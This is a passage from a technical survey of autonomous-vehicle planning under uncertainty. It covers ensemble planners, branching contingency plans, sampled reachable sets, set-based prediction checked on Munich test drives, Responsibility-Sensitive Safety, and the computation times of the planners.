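If a neural network generates the futures, all of them can be wrong in a scene unlike anything in its training data, however many the planner draws. An ensemble of networks can sometimes reveal this, because the predictions of networks trained on slightly different data tend to be similar in familiar scenes and may differ in unfamiliar ones.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built a planner on this idea and called the method robust imitative planning. Its networks learn from recorded expert driving. Network $k$ estimates $q_k(y \mid x)$, the likelihood that an expert in scene $x$ would drive trajectory $y$. The networks therefore score the ego vehicle's own plans and do not separately predict other cars. The disagreement about a plan is the variance of the scores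 across the ensemble:

$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y \mid x)\big].$$

Disagreement between the networks differs from uncertainty about what a driver will do. If every network assigns a 50% probability to an expert turning left at a junction, the behaviour is hard to predict but the disagreement is zero. More data would reduce disagreement but would not make the drivers more predictable.

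The planner can combine the scores in two ways. It can choose the plan that the most pessimistic network rates highest, or the plan with the best average score:

$$\max_y \min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_y \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k(y \mid x),$$

where $K$ is the number of networks. A further term rewards plans that end near the destination. Suppose three networks score one plan at −1, −1 and −6, and another at −3 each. The first plan has the better average (−2.7), but the worst-case planner chooses the second, because no network considers it very unlikely.

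Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one town of the CARLA driving simulator and tested them on roads that the training data did not contain. They compared both planners with a single network and with a planner that trusts the most optimistic member:

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Most optimistic member | 69% | 75% | 6% |
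| Average of members | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Worst member | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Each figure is the share of runs in which the car reached its destination without an infraction, out of 40 to 70 runs per type of road. The ensemble about doubled the success rate at roundabouts, but even the best planner failed there more often than it succeeded. With this number of runs, the differences between the average and the worst member are too small to show which is better.

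The ensemble's disagreement also helped to identify crashes in advance, but a single network's likelihood did not. For each method, the researchers collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. In a second version of the method, the car hands control to an expert when disagreement exceeds a threshold, and the networks learn from the expert's actions. Success rates rose with the number of demonstrations, though the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot. The networks can also forget what they learned earlier.

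The main weakness of an ensemble is that its members can share an error. Each network learns from a random resample of the same recordings, which contains about 63% of the originals, so any two networks see much of the same data. If there is no roundabout in the recordings, there is none in any resample. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. Then

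$$\text{expected disagreement} = (1-\rho)\sigma^2, \qquad \text{error variance left after averaging} \ge \rho\sigma^2.$$

If the members are typically wrong by 2 m and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their predictions spread by only about 0.9 m, while about 1.8 m of error remains however many members the ensemble has. Choosing the worst member doesn't remove this error either, because its prediction is pessimistic only relative to the others.

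Six years after robust imitative planning, Zheng and colleagues still find that methods for unfamiliar scenes rely mostly on testing rather than formal guarantees. They describe a 2024 system that uses a large language model instead of an ensemble. A fast check compares the scene with familiar ones, and if it looks abnormal, a slower step determines the response. Meanwhile, a planner keeps several fallback trajectories available so the car can act safely before the slower step finishes.

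### Plans that split later

Keeping options open is also useful in ordinary traffic. A single trajectory that is safe in every sampled future may be very slow or may not exist. The ego vehicle can instead use a branching plan, also called a contingency plan, which has a shared first part and then a separate continuation for each predicted future. The vehicle will soon see which future is coming true and can then follow the matching continuation. Yang and colleagues' pair of trajectories, which are identical for the first 0.4 seconds, is a small example.

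Zheng and colleagues give a general form. Each branch $b$ has its own states $x_k^b$ and controls $u_k^b$ at time step $k$, and a weight $w_b$ that may come from the probability of that future. Leaving out the cost of the final state, the planner solves

$$\text{minimise } \sum_b w_b \sum_k c(x_k^b, u_k^b) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_k^b = u_k^{b'} \;\text{ for } k < \tau(b,b'),$$

and every branch must also be safe. Here $\tau(b,b')$ is the first moment at which the ego vehicle can tell futures $b$ and $b'$ apart. Until then it must act the same way in both. Without this rule, the plan would cheat by braking only in the future in which the other car is about to turn.

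Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s and is 40 m from a point where an oncoming car may turn across its path. It can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 22.5 m to stop. If the other driver's intention will be clear within one second, the ego vehicle can hold its speed until then and still stop in time. If it takes two seconds, the shared part of the plan has to include braking at about 1.7 m/s². After that, the ego vehicle either stops or speeds up again. A planner that prepared only for the turn would have to brake at 2.8 m/s² to a standstill.

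The weights don't change the minimum braking of 1.7 m/s², because both branches must be safe however unlikely one of them is. The weights do determine whether the ego vehicle brakes harder than that. If a turn is probable, the vehicle brakes harder now so that it can stop more gently later.

The example also shows why the moment of branching matters. If the plan assumes that the other driver's intention will be clear after one second but it becomes clear only after two, the ego vehicle has 10 m left and would need to brake at more than 11 m/s². If the plan allows too much time, the ego vehicle slows down unnecessarily. Many planners fix this moment in advance. Zheng and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2025 that determines it during the drive, either from the expected information gain or from reachable sets.

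Frequent replanning makes the error less serious, provided that each new plan still treats the intention as unclear. A planner that always assumes the intention will become clear in one more second will hold its speed for as long as it can. In the example, the ego vehicle has to start braking after about 1.2 seconds. By then, a planner that still requires another second of constant speed finds no safe branching plan, so it needs a verified fallback.

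Early branching planners prepared for two outcomes, such as another driver yielding or not. Later ones take their branches from learned predictors. LookOut builds them from randomly generated futures, and a 2023 planner also predicts how others will respond to each of the ego vehicle's possible motions. CoPlanner (2026) generates the motion of all vehicles together using a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into trajectories. Its plans share a short first segment and then diverge. Zheng and colleagues note that CoPlanner gives every future the same weight, branches at a fixed time, and does not guarantee that a safe plan will exist in the next cycle.

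A weighted average can hide a rare but severe outcome. Some planners therefore minimise the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst few per cent of futures. With 100 equally likely futures and a level of 5%, the planner averages only the five with the highest cost. It is more cautious than a planner that minimises the ordinary average, but less cautious than one that considers only the worst future.

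The plan is guaranteed to be safe only in the futures that have a branch, whatever the weights. If the planner prepares for an oncoming car to turn or continue straight, it has no plan for a car that starts to turn and then stops in the middle of the junction. Each additional behaviour adds branches, and their number multiplies with each additional road user and each additional point in time at which the plan branches. Three cars with two options each produce eight combinations.

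Branches can also contain sets instead of single trajectories. Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a planner in which one branch covers the reachable set of a road user who may be hidden behind an obstruction. The ego vehicle can then always brake for that road user without having to drive as though one were certainly there. To extend the guarantee beyond the horizon, each branch must end in a state from which the ego vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, as Pek and Althoff's fail-safe trajectories do.

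### Reachable sets from samples

A program can also use samples to approximate a reachable set itself. Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, analyse a method with three steps. The program draws $M$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_M$ from the set $X$ of everything that is uncertain, such as starting states, disturbances or a vehicle's mass. It simulates the end state $f(x_i)$ for each. Then it takes the convex hull of the end states and pads it by a distance $\eta$ on all sides:

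$$\hat{R} = \mathrm{conv}\{f(x_1), \dots, f(x_M)\} \oplus B(\eta),$$

where $B(\eta)$ is a ball of radius $\eta$. Without the padding, the hull would almost always be slightly too small, because random samples rarely hit the extremes exactly.

The guarantee needs three assumptions. Changing the input by some distance must change the end state by at most $L$ times as much. The boundary of the reachable set must come from inputs on the boundary of $X$. And the random draws must have a probability of at least $\Lambda$ of landing within $\eta/(2L)$ of any given point on that boundary. The padded hull then contains the whole reachable set, except with a probability of at most

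$$D\,(1-\Lambda)^M,$$

where $D$ is the number of balls of radius $\eta/(2L)$ needed to cover the boundary of $X$. The proof is short. If every ball contains a sample, every boundary input is within $\eta/L$ of one, so its end state is within $\eta$ of a simulated end state and the padding covers it. The chance that a particular ball receives no sample is at most $(1-\Lambda)^M$, and there are $D$ balls.

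This probability concerns only the program's own random draws, unlike the 5% in scenario optimisation. If the draws turn out well, the set contains every end state that the assumptions allow, however unlikely, and nobody has to know how probable each behaviour is.

For a system with two state variables, controlled by a small neural network, Lew and colleagues calculate that 1,400 samples give a probability of at least 99.99% with $\eta = 0.02$ and $L = 1$. The required number of samples grows very quickly with the number of uncertain inputs. A driver who may choose a new acceleration between −8 and 8 m/s² every half second for three seconds has six inputs, and with a padding of 1 m the bound requires more than ten billion samples. Yet two simulations, one of full braking and one of full acceleration, are enough to find the true range.

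The example suggests simulating only extreme manoeuvres. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) develops this idea for a class of smooth systems in which each sampled direction determines one extreme trajectory. If the directions are spaced closely enough, padding the convex hull of the samples in proportion to the spacing guarantees that it contains the whole reachable set. The program can place the directions on a regular grid, so this guarantee does not depend on chance.

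Padding in proportion to the spacing is often far more than necessary. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove a tighter bound. If no point on the boundary of $X$ is further than $\delta$ from a sample, the error of the hull is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L}{r} + H\right)\delta^2, \qquad \text{compared with the simple bound } L\delta.$$

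Here $r$ is the radius of a ball that can roll along the boundary of $X$, inside and outside, without getting stuck, and $H$ is an upper limit on how fast the derivative of $f$ changes. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter.

The acceleration disc shows how much difference this makes. At the default limit of 8 m/s², its radius is 36 m after three seconds. If we simulate full acceleration in 36 directions, 10° apart, and treat the inputs as a disc of radius 1, then $L = 36$, $r = 1$, $H = 0$ and $\delta = 0.087$. The simple bound requires 3.1 m of padding. The tighter one requires 14 cm, which is exactly the largest gap between the 36-sided hull and the circle.

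The tighter bound requires both the set of allowed inputs and the function $f$ to be smooth. If braking and steering have separate limits, the input set is a box, which fails this condition because a ball rolling inside it cannot reach the corners. Engineers can enclose the box in a rounded shape, but this adds inputs that the vehicle cannot apply. Small changes to the inputs must also be able to move the end state in every direction. Finally, the method always returns a convex set, so if a car can pass a traffic island on either side, the hull also covers the island.

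A guarantee for a finite number of samples also requires knowing $L$, which can be hard to find. Any simulator can supply samples, but an engineer cannot tell from the samples alone how much the output might change between them. For a small neural network, other software can compute a limit on this change. For a complex simulator with no known limit, the method still produces a set. Lew and colleagues prove that this set becomes accurate as the number of samples grows, but not how accurate it is after a given number.

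In a hardware test, Lew and colleagues used the method to steer a robot that slides across a table on gas thrusters. Its mass could be anywhere from 10 to 18 kg, and the table was tilted slightly by an unknown amount. The planner used 1,000 samples and ran ten times a second. The robot reached the goal safely, but hit an obstacle under a planner that assumed a mass of 14 kg and a level table. The robot had only three unknown quantities, all constant during the manoeuvre, so it is a far easier case for sampling than another driver, who can change acceleration at any moment.

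## What the sets leave out and how cautious they make the car

All the methods described so far ignore some things that other road users could do. Ignoring more of them gives the ego vehicle more room to drive, but also leaves more behavior that it hasn't planned for. Most of the evidence from real traffic concerns the worst-case prediction and comes from the researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who developed it.

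### Lawful behaviour and common behaviour

Koschi and Althoff exclude illegal behaviour from the predicted sets, because without some restriction the ego vehicle could not even pass an oncoming car. But people speed, jaywalk and run red lights every day, so the sets can miss what road users actually do. Pek and Althoff consider it an advantage that, if a collision happens, they can show that another road user broke a traffic rule. Such proof may settle who pays, but it does not make the collision less harmful to a pedestrian.

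As Koschi and his co-authors note, the Vienna Convention requires drivers to take precautions to avoid endangering pedestrians, including those who break the rules. Another article forbids "any behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic", which is also a reason for a car not to stop for every imaginable danger.

For pedestrians, the exclusion is therefore conditional. As long as someone on the pavement could still stop before the kerb, the program assumes that they will step onto the road only at a crossing. Once they are too close to stop, it predicts that they will step onto the road and halt as soon as possible. If they keep walking, it allows for them crossing the whole road within a strip 2 m wide at right angles to it.

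Suppose someone walks straight towards the kerb at 1.4 m/s. The program assumes that pedestrians slow down at 0.6 m/s², so this person needs 1.6 m to stop, and the prediction changes about 1.2 seconds before they reach the kerb. In that time a car at 50 km/h travels 16 m, roughly the distance it needs to stop if it reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². Real pedestrians can stop within a step or two, so the low limit gives the car an earlier warning than it needs. But someone walking along the edge of the pavement who suddenly turns into the road gives much less warning.

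### Checks against recorded behaviour

A prediction meant to contain all lawful behaviour should at least contain the behaviour in recordings. In *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, Althoff and Magdici tested an early version on 1,074 vehicles, which cameras on nearby buildings had filmed on a 600 m stretch of US highway 101 in Los Angeles one morning in June 2005. The program predicted the next two seconds from each recorded moment, and every vehicle stayed inside its predicted occupancy.

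This was a fairly easy test. The prediction allowed accelerations of up to 10 m/s², which gives a disc with a radius of 20 m after two seconds, compared with 16 m for the present default. Drivers in morning motorway traffic rarely come close to either limit. Even with no failures among 1,074 vehicles, up to about 0.3% of drivers on such a road could leave the set.

For pedestrians, Koschi and his co-authors used recordings of 400 people, 11 tracked from a moving vehicle and 389 from a street scene in Zurich. They included only people who were walking, and their prediction assumed accelerations of at most 0.6 m/s² and speeds of at most 2 m/s. Again, nobody left the predicted area. After two seconds, the acceleration limit adds only 1.2 m to the area's radius. For the 11 people tracked from the vehicle, the prediction also allowed for speed errors of up to 1.5 m/s, which can add another 3 m,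 so this allowance may explain much of the success. The Zurich recordings are better evidence for the acceleration limit because their allowance for speed errors was only 0.15 m/s.

Neither check tested the most disputed exclusions. The motorway had no junctions and no oncoming lane to swerve into. The pedestrian check covered the limits on speed and acceleration but not the rules that keep people off the road.

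Althoff and Magdici also tested whether the sets are larger than necessary by searching for manoeuvres that would take a simulated BMW 320i as far as possible in every direction. Their detailed model included the car's suspension, tyres and the load on each wheel. They searched with rapidly exploring random trees, a method that repeatedly picks a random target and extends the nearest manoeuvre found so far towards it. In every time interval, the simulated car got close to the edges of the predicted occupancy, so the sets are not much larger than the area a skilled or reckless driver could reach. Their size comes mainly from the assumption that any driver might use a car's full abilities at any moment.

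### Four drives to Munich and back

On the afternoon of 13 March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran their prediction in a BMW 7 series on four 17 km drives, on urban and rural roads with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. The 163,715 detected and 211,863 phantom road users mentioned earlier come from these drives, an average of about 5.5 detected and 7.1 phantom road users in each of the 29,818 planning cycles. The authorities had not yet approved automated driving with this system, so the researchers computed the ego vehicle's trajectories afterwards.

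The table shows how often the program had to relax an assumption, as a share of its predictions for moving road users (90,779 for motor vehicles, 15,650 for pedestrians and 4,770 for cyclists):

| Assumption | Motor vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum acceleration | 0.03% | 6.91% | 0.59% |
| Maximum speed | 0% | 5.83% | 0.27% |
| At most 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | – | – |
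| Limited engine power | 0.83% | – | – |
| No reversing | 2.01% | – | 0.27% |
| Staying in the permitted lanes and on the road | 2.27% | – | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to noisy measurements or missing map data and the rest to people who broke the assumptions, but they don't say how many belong to each group. Some of the values are clearly noise. The highest acceleration measured for a pedestrian was about 6.9 m/s², as much as a car achieves in hard braking, and the highest for a motor vehicle was 14.6 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver. The violations of the pedestrian speed limit look more genuine. The program raised that limit from 2 to 3.4 m/s on average, which is a jogging pace, so many of these people may have been running.

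The figure for cyclists is probably high because the map did not always contain a lane for them. Without a lane, only the acceleration disc limits the prediction. At the default limit of 3.5 m/s², the disc has a radius of almost 16 m after three seconds and can cover the ego vehicle's lane. This happened with a cyclist riding next to the ego vehicle. At the same time, the map did not show that an oncoming car had to give way, so the prediction allowed that car to turn across the ego vehicle's path. The planner found no safe trajectory.

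Faults of this kind make the car more cautious but do not weaken the guarantee, because relaxing an assumption always enlarges the set. The caution passengers would experience therefore depends heavily on the car's map and sensors.

The drives tested the handling of hidden road users less thoroughly than one might expect from the number of phantoms. The software treated the field of view as a rectangle, 100 m along the road and 60 m across it, and ignored obstructions inside it. It therefore placed phantoms at the edges of this rectangle but none behind parked vans.

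### How often the fallback would have taken over

Pek and Althoff used recordings from the same afternoon to estimate how often their safety layer would have overruled the human driver. They treated the driver's current steering and acceleration as the intended trajectory. Several times a second, they checked whether the planner could find a fail-safe trajectory with a horizon of five seconds. They report the results for the drive with the most interventions. The planner succeeded in 6,056 of 6,157 checks. The researchers then examined the other 101 (1.6%) by hand and judged 47 interventions to be justified and 54 to be false alarms:

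| Judgement | Cause | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Justified | The car's picture of its surroundings was very uncertain | 18 |
| Justified | A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 |
| False alarm | The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 |
| False alarm | The solver failed although the situation was safe | 14 |
| False alarm | A vehicle ahead left the mapped area | 7 |

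"Justified" here means that the car was unsafe under the researchers' assumptions, even if a collision wasn't close. In 26 cases the driver was following too closely, which many people do every day without an accident. An autonomous vehicle could avoid these interventions by keeping a larger gap. In another 18, the car's information was too poor to rule out a collision. If those count as false alarms, the total is 72, or 1.2% of all checks. Only three checks, all from one situation, involved another road user doing something sudden.

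All 54 false alarms resulted from gaps in the software or the map. In one example, the driver began to turn right, and the program predicted that an oncoming car would turn left into the same road because it had no information about who had priority. The seven cases in which a vehicle left the map all involved one car, which drove into a parking area. Better maps and a more reliable solver could prevent most of these errors without excluding any lawful behaviour.

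The false alarms were also short. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. At the average speed on these drives, 12.3 m/s, the car would have braked at about 2.1 m/s². Pek and Althoff think that passengers would not have noticed the slowdown immediately, but most passengers would feel braking that hard, and a driver close behind would have to brake as well.

The intervention study supports only the claim that the safety module would have interrupted this drive occasionally and briefly. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a TUM press release about the group's earlier simulations, Althoff makes the stronger claim that the module causes no loss of driving performance.

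Even that applies to only one route on one afternoon, and the ego vehicle had the right of way on most of it. A route with more junctions where it must give way would probably produce more interventions. A person was driving, so no intervention actually took place. If the car had braked, its position would have differed from the recorded one, and the traffic behind it would have reacted. The researchers chose the least favourable of their four drives, so the other three would have looked better.

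### Which acceleration limits applied

The number of interventions also depends on the limits the program uses for other road users' braking and acceleration. Pek and Althoff do not state these limits separately for the intervention study. Their only parameter table, which they label as being for the driving experiments, contains the lower limits mentioned earlier (5 m/s² for vehicles and 0.6 m/s² for pedestrians, instead of the default 8 and 1).

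The researchers almost certainly changed at least some of the table's values for the recorded drives. The table limits the ego vehicle to 15 m/s, but parts of the route had a speed limit of 27.8 m/s. Under the table's limit, the planner would have failed whenever the driver went faster than 15 m/s, and none of the 101 failures is of this kind. It is unclear whether the researchers also changed the acceleration limits.

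If the lower limits did apply, the higher default limits would have led to more interventions. Suppose both cars travel at 12.3 m/s and the ego vehicle reacts within 0.3 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², as in the table. It needs a gap of 7.5 m if the car ahead can brake at 5 m/s², but about 13 m if that car can brake at 8 m/s². A driver who follows at 10 m passes the check with the lower limit but fails it with the higher one, unless there is room to swerve. Pek and Althoff would count this failure as justified, because the driver has violated the safe distance. At junctions, larger sets would also block more safe turns, so the false-alarm rate with the default values would be at least 0.9%.

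Koschi and Althoff did use the default limits on the same drives, and report that the planner failed to find a safe trajectory in only a few situations. This suggests that the larger sets still leave enough room to drive. However, they do not say how many situations there were, and their horizon was three seconds instead of five, which keeps the sets much smaller. At 8 m/s², the acceleration disc has a radius of 36 m after three seconds and 100 m after five.

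### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and IEEE 2846

The same choice of limits arises in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. Like legal safety, RSS aims to ensure that an autonomous vehicle never causes a collision. It does so with prescribed distances and responses in place of reachable sets. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

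$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{acc}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{acc}}$ during that time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$.

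If both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is one second, $a_{\text{acc}}$ is 2 m/s² and $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 56.5 m when the front car may brake at 8 m/s² and 41.5 m when it may brake at only 5 m/s². For the same values, the safe-distance rule used for the fail-safe trajectories gives 45 and 30 m. These gaps are shorter because the rule assumes that the rear car does not accelerate before it brakes. Under both rules, lowering the front car's assumed braking from 8 to 5 m/s² shortens the required gap by 15 m.

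Pek and Althoff also object that RSS relies on other people's common sense. They add that it lacks a formal specification, which makes trajectories hard to verify while the car is driving.

Supporters of RSS can reply that legal safety also relies on other people's behaviour, since its guarantee fails if a driver brakes harder than the assumed limit or suddenly crosses the centre line. The complaint about a missing specification also seems too strong for the distance rule above, which a program can check once someone has chosen the numbers. In their paper on the prediction, Koschi and Althoff describe their specification as in line with RSS. They see RSS as defining acceptable behaviour for the ego vehicle, while theirs defines it for everyone else.

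The set-based method covers more situations than RSS, which needs a suitable distance rule for each type of encounter. A reachable set automatically includes combinations of braking, turning and changing lanes that nobody has listed. However, the set-based method needs more computation and depends more on the map, and this dependence caused most of the false alarms near Munich.

The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists quantities that a safety model has to bound, such as how hard a car ahead may brake. It requires the bounds to cover reasonably foreseeable behaviour but does not prescribe the numbers. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the standard while one assumes that the car ahead brakes at up to 5 m/s² and the other assumes 8 m/s², with the difference in following distance calculated above. There are reasons not to fix the numbers, since suitable values vary between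 a motorway and a street outside a school, and a fixed number could soon be out of date. But a regulator or a passenger learns little from a car's compliance unless the manufacturer also publishes its values.

Foreseeable behaviour is also different from lawful behaviour. Jaywalking is unlawful in many places but easy to foresee. A full emergency stop on an empty road is foreseeable only in the sense that it occasionally happens, yet the set-based prediction allows for one at every moment. The Munich group already departs from the law where experience suggests it should, allowing for 20% speeding and for an inattentive pedestrian who might cross. By the same reasoning, it would have to raise the maximum speed it assumes for pedestrians. Even if noise explains half of the cases in which pedestrians on the test drives exceeded 2 m/s, the other half would still make up 3% of predictions, which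 is far too many to call running unforeseeable.

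## What the computation costs

*An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning* (Yun, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 ms as the typical time allowed for a planning cycle in Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs on real vehicles. A car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in that time, so a safety check that takes longer applies to a situation that has already changed.

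### How the cost grows

The collision game is the method most sensitive to the number of state variables, because the program stores a value for every point on a grid. With 101 points per variable, models with three and six variables need

$$101^3 \approx 1.03 \text{ million} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 101^6 \approx 1.06 \text{ trillion}$$

points. At four bytes per value, the first table takes 4 MB and the second 4 TB. The solver also has to update every point in every time step. At a billion updates a second, one step takes a millisecond on the small grid and about 18 minutes on the large one. Using 51 points per variable still leaves 18 billion points in six dimensions, and neighbouring points are then twice as far apart.

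Set propagation needs no grid. Mapping a zonotope with $p$ generators and $n$ state variables takes $n^2p$ multiplications. Capping the order at $\rho$ limits the zonotope to $\rho n$ generators, so the mapping takes at most $\rho n^3$ multiplications. Doubling the number of variables multiplies this work by eight, whereas it squares the number of grid points. For the Cadillac model, with seven variables and an order of 200, the mapping takes about 51 million multiplications over the whole manoeuvre. A laptop can do that in well under a second, so most of the 4.2 s that Althoff and Dolan measured presumably went into bounding the linearisation errors and reducing the zonotopes. Without a cap, every step adds generators, and the total work grows with the square of the number of steps.

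In set-based prediction, each simple model has a formula for its occupancy, so the work is roughly the number of road users times the number of time intervals times the number of models. Koschi and Althoff found in experiments that computation time grows linearly with the prediction horizon. The number of road users is harder to plan for because it can vary from a few to more than 100 at a busy junction, as Gruber and Althoff point out in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*.

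Simulating more futures takes proportionally more work, but the running time of neural networks that predict all road users together depends less on the number of road users. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) reports that the number of road users and lane segments only marginally affected the running time of several such networks on a graphics processor. The small predictor in *MAVEN-T* (2026) took 11.2 ms for five road users and 18.4 ms for 30, or about 1.6 times as long for six times as many road users.

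Diffusion models are slower because they refine a noisy trajectory in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Yun and colleagues measured a diffusion planner that generates the motion of up to 33 road users together, including the ego vehicle. With $N$ refinement steps, its running time is approximately

$$T = T_{\text{scene}} + (N+1)\,T_{\text{step}},$$

where $T_{\text{scene}}$ is the time to encode the map and the current traffic. With 27.5 ms for the scene, 2.3 ms per step and $N = 10$, this gives 53 ms. The original software encoded the scene again in every step, which would take 328 ms on the same processor.

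A diffusion model must repeat all its steps for each future it samples. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) tested how much extra samples improve predictions of 12 pedestrians' paths. They scored how much probability the prediction gave to what actually happened, and lower scores are better. The average score was −20.1 with 64 futures and −43.6 with 256. Their own method scored −60.6 with a single diffusion pass per predicted path. It uses a small extra network to estimate how quickly the probability falls off on either side of the path, so it doesn't need to measure the spread from samples. The result is a normal distribution around each path, which carries no guarantee.

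An ensemble of $K$ networks takes about $K$ times the computation of one. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025), which concerns a network that predicts how fast programs run, reports that an ensemble of five took 10.5 ms and 620 MB of memory on an embedded computer, five times as much as a single network. Conformal prediction adds almost no computation during the drive, because the program can work out the radius beforehand.

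### Measured times

The table includes two large generative planners, SimWAM and DriveWAM. In *Trailblazer-F*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran both on a computer in a vehicle. The Orin is a small Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots.

| Task | Horizon | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-based prediction of all road users (Koschi and Althoff) | 2 s | Test car, Intel i7-6900K slowed to 1.2 GHz | Mean 9.86 ms, standard deviation 12.02 ms |
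| Set-based prediction (Pek and Althoff) | 5 s | Probably the same computer | Mean 20.1 ms |
| Fail-safe planning (Pek and Althoff) | 5 s | Probably the same computer | Mean 16.1 ms |
| Anytime check against three vehicles (Gruber and Althoff) | 1.7 s | Intel i7-7820HQ, one thread | 12 ms |
| Ego vehicle's reachable set (Althoff and Dolan) | 7.5 s | Laptop | 4.2 s |
| Full set of one vehicle, uncertain model (Das and Ornik) | 1.65 s | AMD Ryzen 7 5800H | 457 ms |
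| Reach of that vehicle in one direction (Das and Ornik) | 1.65 s | AMD Ryzen 7 5800H | 154 ms |
| Control loop with boxes for 1,024 candidate plans (Gould and colleagues) | 0.6 s | Desktop with Nvidia RTX 3090 | About 17 ms |
| Small learned predictor, 5 to 30 road users (*MAVEN-T*) | 5 s in the main tests | Orin | 11.2 to 18.4 ms |
| Diffusion-based predictor C2F-TP, 5 to 30 road users (*MAVEN-T*) | 5 s in the main tests | Orin | 48.7 to 84.1 ms |
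| Diffusion planner, 10 steps (Yun and colleagues) | 8 s | Intel i9-12900KS | 53 ms |
| SimWAM, original and accelerated (Hu and colleagues) | 8 waypoints | Orin | 1,710 and 870 ms |
| DriveWAM, original and accelerated (Hu and colleagues) | 8 waypoints | Orin | 5,105 and 3,733 ms |

These times are not directly comparable because the hardware, tasks and software differ. Hardware alone can change a result several times over. The original SimWAM took 460 ms and DriveWAM 1,016 ms on a server's graphics processor, and they were 3.7 and 5 times slower, respectively, on the Orin. Gould and colleagues' figure covers a whole control loop, while Yun and colleagues' excludes preparing the input data. Some of the programs ran in MATLAB, and Pek and Althoff's planner mixed Python with C++.

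The two measurements of set-based prediction are roughly consistent. Predicting 2 s ahead took 9.86 ms, so predicting 5 s ahead should take about 25 ms if the time grows in proportion to the horizon. Pek and Althoff measured 20.1 ms, but they processed the recordings after the drives and so may have used a different computer. In the three driving tests they describe in detail, verifying a trajectory took 13, 26 and 23 ms.

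Generative planners' computation times vary widely, even on vehicle hardware. The accelerated SimWAM still takes 870 ms, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 17 m. Hu and colleagues show four moments of a real overtaking manoeuvre, in which the car was moving at 1 to 2.6 m/s. *Safe and Stylized Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving via Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a smaller planner that took about 93 ms on an Orin in a test vehicle, including 66.5 ms for 15 refinement steps.

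### The slowest cycle

Every planning cycle has its own deadline, so a low average computation time is not enough. Koschi and Althoff state that their prediction is fast enough for 50 cycles a second, which leaves 20 ms for each. The mean computation time is 9.86 ms, about half of that. But the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and no cycle can take negative time, so a minority of very slow cycles must cause much of the spread. A cycle one standard deviation above the mean takes 21.9 ms and misses the deadline.

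The mean and standard deviation give only an upper limit on how often the prediction takes 100 ms or longer. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of cycles can be $k$ or more standard deviations above the mean. For 100 ms, $k$ is 7.5, so the limit is 1.7% of cycles. At ten cycles a second, that would allow a late result about every six seconds. The real rate is probably much lower, but engineers would need data on the longest computation times to know. Koschi and Althoff attribute the outliers mostly to other software on the same computer, so reserving processor time for the prediction might help more than a faster algorithm.

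A late safety check is not necessarily dangerous if the vehicle has a verified fallback. In Gruber and Althoff's method, the vehicle carries out this fallback when the new check doesn't finish in time. A planner without a verified fallback can only continue with an outdated plan.

Some speedups reduce the average computation time more than they shorten the slow cycles. In Hu and colleagues' method, a small network predicts all the remaining refinement steps at once, and the large network checks the predictions in parallel. The program keeps them up to the first one that is too far off, then finishes step by step. It accepted about seven of ten steps on average, and the planning scores hardly changed. But the number accepted varies from scene to scene, which is probably why the standard deviation of the computation time on the Orin tripled, from 49 to 149 ms for SimWAM and from 262 to 778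 ms for DriveWAM. DriveWAM's mean time fell by 27%, but its time at two standard deviations above the mean fell by only 6%, from about 5.6 to 5.3 s. These figures come from just ten runs each.

Published averages can also leave out slow cycles. *MISTY* (2026) reports an average of 10.1 ms for a planner that generates 1,024 candidate trajectories on a desktop graphics card, but this average excludes outlier spikes, which are the cycles most likely to miss a deadline.

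### Coarse sets first

Koschi and Althoff keep their prediction fast partly by storing positions as polygons and all other states as separate intervals. This makes the sets somewhat larger, as boxes do.

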